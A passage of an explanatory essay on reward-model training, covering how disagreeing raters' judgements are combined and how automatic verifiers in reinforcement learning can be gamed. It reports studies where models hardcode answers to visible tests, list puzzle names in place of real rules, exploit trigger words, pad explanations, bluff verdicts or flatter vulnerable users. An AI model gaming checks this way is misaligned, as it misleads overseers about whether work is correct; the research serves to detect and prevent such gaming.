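Relying on people's own later judgement avoids some of the paternalism, since nobody else has to decide what was good for them. Sharma and colleagues call for training that takes account of long-term outcomes for users as well as their immediate satisfaction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *RLHS* by training models to advise people on purchases, restaurants and courses. Before rating the advice, the evaluator saw a simulation of what would happen if the user followed it, including any disappointment. With ordinary feedback, which lacks this simulation, a model could earn a good rating by raising false hopes. In a study with human participants, the models trained with simulated hindsight did more to help people reach their goals and received higher satisfaction ratings.

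This suggests that people's approval can better match what benefits them when they rate with better information. But shopping is a favorable case, because a buyer soon learns whether a television has the promised features. The value of simulated hindsight also depends on how accurate the simulation is.

Real delayed ratings would avoid that weakness but bring back the problem of who responds, since people who had a bad experience may have left by then. Following up with a small random sample would help, and a developer could use the results to check or correct the immediate ratings. For questions with checkable answers, the follow-up could give users the facts, such as whether the booking went through, before asking for a rating. Waiting may not improve ratings of advice about a quarrel, because people may still have heard only their own side a month later.

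## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Better-informed ratings help when people have misjudged an answer, but not when they want different things. After a serious diagnosis, some patients want the survival figures first and others would rather hear about treatment. Both groups may have good reasons for rating the same answer differently. A reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, so training it means combining their ratings by some rule, whether or not the developer has thought about which one.

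### A narrow majority

Suppose that 51% of users value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.9, while the other 49% value X at 0 and Y at 1. X wins a vote by 51 to 49. But the average value of X is only 0.51, while that of Y is 0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 1, or about 0.95. Choosing Y instead of X would lower the value by only 0.1 for each user in the majority and raise it by 1 for each user in the minority. The vote doesn't show this difference because it records which answer each person prefers but not by how much.

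Training then magnifies the narrow win. A reward model fitted to these votes with the pairwise-comparison formula gives X a lead of log(51/49), or 0.04. For a model that starts out giving each answer half the time, training raises X's share to 60% if b, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.1. If b is 0.01, X's share rises to 98%, and the average value of an answer falls from 0.73 to 0.52. Many developers also reduce the comparisons to a majority verdict before training, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Every label would then favor X, and the reward model would be trained as if the 51% preference were unanimous.

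*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic case. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gets slightly more relevant answers, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

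### Borda count and the choice of alternatives

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary reward-model training follows a known voting rule, the Borda count. If a reward model has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer drawn from the candidates.

The reason is fairly simple. Training reduces the loss as far as possible when, for every answer,

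average predicted win rate = average actual win rate

with both averages taken over the answers it might face. The right-hand side is the Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must put the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

In an election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

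| Voters | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respected voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. C wins the Borda count with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which starts from the head-to-head results and drops the narrowest one if they form a circle, elects B.

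Without A, which came last under Borda, B beats C by 13 votes to 10. C had been ahead only because 15 voters preferred it to A, while 11 preferred B to A. Similarly, a reward model's ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers people happened to compare them with.

Near-duplicates cause the same problem, and Halpern and colleagues expect them to be common because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. If we put A back, add a paraphrase of B, and assume voters split evenly between the two versions of B, then counting all the head-to-head votes each answer wins gives B 35.5 and C 35. B leads again, though no one has changed their mind. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

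Borda has the advantage of favoring answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, which may be what a developer wants from a general-purpose assistant. Critics say it also favors bland answers.

### How much value comparisons can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss from working with comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average value to the average value the method achieves. In the 51/49 example, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.51, or about 1.9.

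Their analysis puts all values between 0 and 1 and assumes that each person follows the pairwise-comparison formula, with the gap in value between the two answers multiplied by a number s. The larger s is, the more consistently people pick the answer they value more. With s at 5, the majority in the 51/49 example would pick X only 62% of the time, because they only slightly prefer it, while the minority would pick Y 99% of the time. Y would win 68% of the votes. X wins only when s is above about 39, when the majority picks X at least 98% of the time. Careful raters therefore make the problem worse, because the comparisons show how strongly people feel only through how often they pick the answer they value less.

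If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

which is about 2.5 when s is 5. To prove this, the researchers imagine a small minority that values one answer at 1 and the rest at 0, and a large majority that slightly prefers any of the others. They choose the sizes of the groups so that every comparison splits evenly. The data then give no clue about which answer the minority needs.

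Ordinary reward-model training does worse. Without a limit on drift, its distortion can reach roughly s when s is large, about twice the unavoidable minimum. With a limit on drift, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s. This can happen when most comparisons involve a popular answer that the trained model can hardly ever give. The reward model scores the remaining answers mainly by how often people prefer them to the popular one, so it may rank them in the wrong order.

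A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum with or without a limit on drift. Instead of using a reward score, it trains the model towards a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. Among the 23 voters, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so any single answer would lose a majority vote to another. The ideal mix for them is B 64% of the time, A 27% and C, the Borda winner, 9%.

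But Nash learning doesn't solve the problem in the 51/49 example. If people vote consistently, X beats Y head to head, so without a drift penalty the method would produce X every time. Its advantage is a better worst case, and these proofs don't show how much that matters on ordinary data.

The same mathematics applies to choosing between finished models. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by fitting the pairwise-comparison formula to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top model could therefore be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

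### Unanimous preferences that training can reverse

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward-model training against two basic standards for voting rules. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

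"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" proves that training can violate two conditions when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. Pareto optimality requires ranking one answer above another if everyone prefers it, and pairwise majority consistency requires following the majority's preferences whenever they form a consistent ranking. Without the shared weights, and with every pair compared equally often, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, which always satisfies Pareto optimality. The Pareto failure therefore comes from the shared weights. Raising the score of one short, formal answer also raises the scores of other short or formal answers, so training may get a unanimous comparison wrong to fit a larger number of others.

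Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both standards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes another approach, turning people's preferences into constraints on the reward. It removes enough majority preferences to break any circles, but never a unanimous one. Any reward that satisfies the remaining constraints is Pareto optimal and consistent with majorities. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) applies the same theory to written principles, treating each as a voter. It argues that Pareto optimality matters more in this setting because there are only a few voters.

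I expect outright reversals to be rare with large reward models, but the proofs don't show how often they happen, and even Halpern and colleagues think perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. Pareto optimality also depends on the quality of the judgements. If everyone prefers the flattering answer, a Pareto-optimal reward model must score that answer higher.

### The case for choosing the rule openly

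Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose the rule for combining people's judgements, with help from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. In one of their designs, several people rank the same answers, an explicit voting rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, then uses it to simulate a representative population and combines the simulated ratings.

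One objection is that the theory doesn't determine which rule to use. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always meet four conditions: it produces a consistent order, it respects unanimous preferences, it decides between A and B using only people's preferences between those two, and it doesn't make one person a dictator. Developers have to give up at least one of these, and the Borda count fails the third.

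People can also misreport their preferences to get their way. Suppose three people honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. Using the median (the middle rating) prevents this, because it is 6 either way. But the median also ignores how strongly people feel. In the 51/49 example, the median value is 1 for X and 0.9 for Y, so X wins again.

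Conitzer and colleagues ask whether experienced raters' votes should count for more than others', which would be unacceptable in an election but may be sensible for a medical question. Asking several people to rank every set of answers also costs several times as much as asking one.

### Large samples and representative ones

No voting rule can count people whom the developer never asked. A larger sample reduces random error but does nothing about a skew in who responds:

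typical error² = skew² + p × (1 − p) / n

Here p is the share of the sampled group who prefer an answer, n is the number of people who respond, and the skew is the gap between p and the true share.

Suppose that 45% of users prefer X, and that they are one and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else, which can easily happen when users choose whether to press a feedback button. With a million responses, X would appear to have 55% support, with a margin of error of only 0.1 points. The developer would be almost certain of the wrong winner. A random sample of 1,000 users would have a margin of error of 3 points and would pick the wrong winner less than once in 1,000 tries. Even 24 randomly chosen users would give an estimate about as accurate as the million responses.

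Real random samples are harder to get because some of the people invited will decline. The developer also has to decide which population to sample. In the Pell Grant example, a perfect random sample of customers would still consist mostly of well-off families. Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting from everyone the system affects and borrowing methods from citizens' assemblies to choose a smaller group that represents them.

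### What OpenAI asked a thousand people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company tried to consult a broader public by recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

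The participants agreed with this model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on which prompts and answers OpenAI chose, and on how the model interpreted the rules. Participants also had to read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

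According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report on the survey, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also supported political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale targeting. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants had also supported. The survey was therefore advisory. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, since participants judged one conversation at a time and couldn't see what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. But OpenAI didn't ask them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

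Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the reasons behind the rankings in *CoVal*, as around 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Some of these criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context.

To score an answer on the full list, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average rating that only the person who wrote it rated. Their shorter list keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt, and they acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in the group. In a follow-up study, both lists predicted an individual's choice between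 two answers just over 60% of the time, but matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

### Weighting, separate models and minimum guarantees

The table shows what the main remedies would do in the 51/49 example if they worked perfectly.

| Method | Answer given | Average value | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal votes | X | 0.51 | Who prefers which answer |
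| Extra weight for the minority | Y | 0.95 | Who deserves more weight, and why |
| A reward model for each group | X to the majority, Y to the minority | 1 | Which group each user belongs to |
| A personal model for each user | X to the majority, Y to the minority | 1 | Each user's own preferences |
| Minimum guarantee for each group | Y | 0.95 | How much each group values each answer |

Weighting works best for correcting a skewed sample. If a survey reached too few older people, the developer can give more weight to those who responded, though this helps only if they resemble the older people who didn't. In the 51/49 example the sample is already representative. Giving each member of the minority 5% more weight would make Y win, but the developer would need evidence that the minority has more at stake.

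Developers who train separate reward models usually group raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices. They can then show a user several answers or pick the model that best fits what the user says they want. They can also choose between the groups' answers at random, which preserves variety but achieves an average value of only 0.73 in the example. Grouping by demographics can misrepresent individuals, since many people disagree with others of their age or nationality.

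A minimum guarantee means choosing the answer that is best for whichever group does worst. Here that is Y, which gives nobody less than 0.9, whereas X gives the minority 0. One comparison per person can't reveal these values, but Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two can be enough under certain assumptions. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. A minimum guarantee can give a small group with extreme views a veto, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

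The researchers tested a related idea on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of judgements preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into misbehaving. They then trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the figure to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer on harmless prompts fell from 68% to 66%. The disagreement was between two sets of instructions, so the method still needs testing on groups of people who want different things.

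Personal models come closest to giving everyone what they want. Training one from scratch for each user would take far too much data, so developers adjust a shared model using a handful of each user's choices. But a model that adapts to each person can also learn which users to flatter, as in the experiment where a model singled out vulnerable users. Halpern and colleagues add that such a model may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

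Personalisation also can't settle disagreements about answers that affect people other than the user. A personal model could have given the participants in OpenAI's survey the tailored political content they wanted, but the voters who received that content would have had no say in the model's training.

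## Building an automatic check for correct answers

If a program is supposed to sort a list, anyone can run it and see whether the list comes out sorted. For tasks like this, developers can score responses with an automatic verifier instead of collecting opinions. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

RLVR can go wrong in two ways. The verifier may accept wrong work, such as a program that passes its tests but fails in use. Or it may mark every answer correctly but award points in a way that encourages the wrong behaviour, such as guessing. Better tests reduce false acceptances, but discouraging guessing requires different points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". Even a verifier without these faults measures only whether answers are correct, and the Oxford medical trial found that correct answers may not help the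 people using the model.

### Comparing answers and running tests

A verifier usually finds the final answer to a mathematical problem by looking for a marker, such as a box around it, and then standardizes its format, for example by removing spaces. It then compares the answer with the reference answer. It may require identical text, allow a small numerical difference, or use algebra software that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. A verifier can also run software tests, or check a proof if the model writes it in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every step against the rules of logic.

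These procedures all check only the marked answer or the program's behaviour, so a model can't raise its score by flattering the user or sounding confident. They also score every response, so developers don't have to correct for which users chose to leave a rating.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends mostly on what it checks. Rules for comparing answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, and on general science questions they reject 42% to 65% of them. Small differences in settings also matter a lot. One audit in the survey rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical ways and ran them through four configurations of popular verifiers. The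 strictest accepted 54% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95%.

Software tests can accept incorrect code because they try only some of the possible inputs. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

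### When gaming the tests pays better

Suppose a model can approach a programming problem in two ways. It can try to solve the problem, which produces a correct program 40% of the time, and correct programs pass every test. Or it can write code only for the tests it can see, for example by returning the expected output for each listed input. This code passes the visible tests 95% of the time but is never correct.

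If a program gets a reward of 1 for passing the check and 0 for failing, honest programming averages 0.40 and gaming the check averages 0.95. Training therefore makes gaming more common, so the pass rate rises from 40% towards 95% while the share of correct programs falls from 40% towards zero.

Now the developer adds hidden tests that catch a share h of the gamed programs. Honest programming pays better only if

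0.95 × (1 − h) < 0.40, which means h > 1 − 0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 0.58

The hidden tests must therefore catch about 58% of the gamed code before writing honest code earns a higher reward than gaming. Catching half isn't enough, because gaming would still earn 0.475.

Even 58% may be too low, because the 40% is an average over many problems and training usually compares responses to the same problem. If the model solves a problem honestly one time in ten, the hidden tests must catch 89% of gamed code to remove the incentive to game. If it never solves the problem honestly, gaming is the only way to get any reward, so the tests must catch all of it. Gaming is therefore likely to appear first on the hardest problems.

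### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual verifier applies the model's rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels. Some well-known models pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name, which explains nothing.

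To catch these lists, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same response again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails.

| Model | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule | Hard puzzles passed only by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% |
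| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% |

With the usual verifier alone, GPT-5 nano would appear to solve 77% of the hard puzzles, far more than GPT-5. On the easiest puzzles, it took no shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues found shortcuts only in models trained with RLVR. However, they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and some RLVR models took no shortcuts, which weakens the comparison. The two large OLMo models are more informative. OLMo-3.1 had more of the same kind of training as OLMo-3, and only OLMo-3.1 took shortcuts.

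The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, changing only the verifier used in training. With the usual verifier, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together for about 250 steps. The reward then kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles stalled, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check as the verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one small model, but it shows that a model can learn to game a fixed metric even without human raters.

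### Why random errors do less harm

Other researchers have found that models can learn well from quite unreliable verifiers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on basic Python problems. At each training step, they reversed the test results for every response to a random share of the problems, so passes became failures and failures became passes.

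With clean results, the trained model scored 89.0% on other problems, up from 48.7% before training. Its score stayed within one percentage point of 89.0% with up to 20% of the groups reversed, and within about two points with 30% reversed. The true losses could be larger, since the plausible range at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. If 20% of groups are reversed, their pushes cancel an equal number of good ones, which leaves 60% of the normal push in the right direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) generalises this to a single number:

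J = share of correct responses accepted − share of wrong responses accepted

When J is positive, random errors mainly slow learning down. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when it is negative, the model gets worse. Slower learning can still produce a worse model if the training budget is fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

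This reassurance depends on the errors being random. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, whereas a real verifier with a systematic flaw makes the same mistake whenever a response triggers it. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass, training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for real tests. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached only 70.4%. They ran training only once with each judge, so the exact gap is uncertain.

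### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on long sums to compare the effects of random and repeatable verifier errors. Random errors delayed learning. So did rejecting correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid the format. In a more extreme version, the verifier rejected correct answers written in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese, according to Gupta and Joshi.

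Wrongly accepting a particular kind of response did more damage. When the verifier accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", a model learned to open with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. But once nearly every response earned the full reward, the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% with a clean verifier. When the accepted word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code and make up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

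The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and the programming example shows why. Suppose the model games the visible tests 1% of the time at first. The tests accept fewer than 2% of its wrong programs, so J is about 0.98, which looks excellent. Once the model games the tests on every problem, they accept 95% of its wrong programs and J is 0.05.

Some persistent errors are still hard to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixed the main analyses in advance and then trained small coding models on the same 250 problems. Some models earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per problem, and others by passing a newer set of about 105 per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Yet on new problems, the models trained with the newer tests led by only 0.20 points, and the lead was plausibly no more than 0.75.

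The weak tests did reward bad code. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs in the main experiment that earned a reward but failed the newer tests, and 48% had real bugs. But the models had written the same kinds of wrong program before training, and their share didn't grow. The 55 wrong programs in the largest category were all different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and the share didn't grow when training was extended to 800. A more capable model might still find such a trick.

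The results are therefore compatible. A false acceptance is most dangerous when the model can find a response that triggers it and produce that response repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion in their survey, though 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

### A task where the true score is known

Researchers usually can't tell how inaccurate a verifier is, because they have no perfect verifier to compare it with. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task for which a perfect verifier exists. A small program decides whether to allow or block an action by an AI agent, based on ten features such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so the researchers could calculate exactly which ones determined each decision. A model then had to explain the decisions,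 and it earned a high true score by citing the features that mattered and no others.

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on this exact score and on seven kinds of degraded verifier. Training on the exact score raised explanation quality from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One degraded verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing every feature always passes this check, so the model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. This verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

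Another verifier checked only whether the response stated the right decision. Nearly every response did, so the reward was almost always the same and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random errors weakened the training, but a model judge and a verifier that confused closely related features both did little harm.

The researchers could largely predict which outcome would occur. Before training, they gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and recorded how often it preferred the worse one and whether it tended to score too high or too low. They also used a short trial run to see how often every response got the same reward. Together, these measurements distinguished the harmful verifiers from the harmless ones, but they were less useful for predicting the amount of harm. The padding verifier did harm in all ten repeat runs, and clear harm in seven,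 but the amount varied.

### What a training record can't reveal

In that experiment, someone watching only the reward would have seen steady improvement. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. If the verifier accepts a share p of all responses and a share q of those are wrong, correct responses make up

p × (1 − q)

of the total. Suppose training raises p from 50% to 70% while q grows from 10% to 40%. The reward has risen by 20 points, but the share of correct responses has fallen from 45% to 42%.

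They also prove that no analysis of the verifier's scores can reveal whether some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier could give the same scores in a world where every accepted response is correct and in one where some are wrong. The training records would then look the same, so any alarm based on them would go off equally often in both worlds, however much data the developer stores.

The proof assumes that the developer has no other information about correctness. A developer can get such information by reading a sample of the accepted responses or running them through better tests. Moya and colleagues used audits of this kind to correct the training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses.

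### Repairing a verifier, in order

Verifiers are easiest to fix before training, so a developer should start by testing the verifier on correct answers in many formats and wrong answers of many kinds. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) automates this with fuzzing, a software-testing technique that tries large numbers of awkward inputs. Ray deliberately wrote verifiers with common bugs, and they accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers and 56% of wrong programs. Because the bugs were deliberate, these figures don't measure how often such bugs occur in practice, but the experiment shows which fixes work.

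For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false acceptances from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. For programs, requiring the function to return the right value instead of just printing it cut false acceptances from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests removed the rest. Ray also found that one existing validator looked strict because it rejected all 80 faulty requests to other software, but it rejected them only because it couldn't read any of them.

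The next step is to find the tasks with weak tests. Zhang took 16 solutions to each task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. This count predicted well where false rewards later appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false rewards. The developer should run every new test on a known correct solution, because in one audit 62% of the repair tests written by language models rejected the correct solution.

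The developer can then block whole kinds of shortcut. Hidden tests make it harder to hardcode answers, changing names defeats shortcuts that rely on a list of them, and removing edit permission stops a model from rewriting the test files. In one set of tasks for AI agents, measures like these cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the real success rate.

During training, the developer should keep checking randomly chosen accepted responses with a stronger method. If 2% of accepted responses use an exploit, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. It's better to find an exploit early because it can be hard to remove. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger.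 After fixing the verifier, a developer would probably do better to return to a version of the model from before the exploit spread.

### When correct marking rewards guessing

A verifier that never makes a mistake still rewards guessing, as in the earlier proof example. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know".

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, calculate the penalty from a threshold t, the probability of being right above which the model should answer. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs

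L = t / (1 − t)

An answer with a probability p of being right is then worth p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3, so the 30% guess is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. (The 2025 version of the paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a misprint.)

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of a 30% guess | Value of an 80% guess |
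|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

No single threshold suits every question. A wrong guess about an acronym does little damage, but one about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the prompt. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams with different marking schemes.

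The researchers tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answers a question twice, compares its two answers and, if they disagree, says it doesn't know. The test used 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of late 2025. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. With an open rubric and a penalty of 1, it raised every model's score, with Gemini rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

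The safeguard also helped when the open rubric set no penalty, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the procedure was different. When the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining.

### Do models follow the stated threshold?

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

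Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%, but with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the mention of abstaining and not to the penalty for a mistake. The threshold had little effect even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be correct.

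A developer who saw only the 91% might conclude that the open rubric had worked. Moon recommends also reporting whether decisions change with the threshold and which questions the model chooses to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly proposes scoring each model over a range of penalties, which would show how large the penalty for errors must be before the model is no longer worth asking.

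Alternatively, a program can apply the threshold outside the model. It asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, adjusts that estimate using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the adjusted estimate is below the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers. The method still depends on good estimates, however. When Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.75.

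Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. People rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, so a model that follows stated rules perfectly may still guess in ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out useful hedges such as "probably 1912, but check".

### When the reward teaches bluffing

Open rubrics are mainly proposed for testing models. Using similar rewards in training is harder because the model's success rate changes as it learns. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied models that had to say whether a program was correct. A model can prove that a program is buggy by giving an input on which it fails, but no finite set of tests can prove that a program is correct. The models therefore received a fixed reward b for the verdict "correct", without any check, and a reward r for "buggy" only if their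 example made the program fail.

On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b. If the model's examples work with probability p, the honest verdict pays p × r on average. Honesty therefore pays better when

p × r / b > 1

For example, if 70% of the model's examples work and r is 1, honesty earns 0.70. A reward of 0.8 for "correct" then favors bluffing, while 0.6 favors honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on two coding models, several versions of a logic task, and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time.

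Training makes bluffs more common, but it also improves the model's examples, which raises p. When the ratio is below 1, the outcome can depend on which happens faster. To isolate the effect of the improvement, one experiment compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate. On one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the checker became less honest and then recovered, giving the honest verdict 68% to 85% of the time. All four trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing.

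Making the reward for finding bugs much larger isn't safe either, because at a ratio of 3, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. It worked better to start with a large reward for honest verdicts and cut it after p rose. On a harder logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, while models trained at that ratio from the start fell as low as 4% to 15%.

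The same arithmetic applies to rewards for "I don't know", except that here the easy strategy is to always abstain. One way to apply a threshold is to give a correct answer a reward of 1, "I don't know" a reward of t, and a wrong answer 0. With t at 0.75, a model that answers 70% of problems correctly gets more reward by abstaining on all of them, unless it can tell which ones it will get right. Training could then teach it to give up on problems it might have learned to solve. The results suggest starting with a small reward for abstaining and raising it as the model improves. The models in these experiments had fewer than 4 billion parameters, so the exact limits may differ for larger ones.

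### Rubrics and model judges

Ordinary code can't check whether a condolence letter is kind or a treatment plan is sensible. For such tasks, developers can write a rubric that lists criteria and the points each is worth, then have a language model judge which criteria a response meets. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. A response that does everything except ask about other symptoms would earn 7 out of 10 points, a reward of 0.7.

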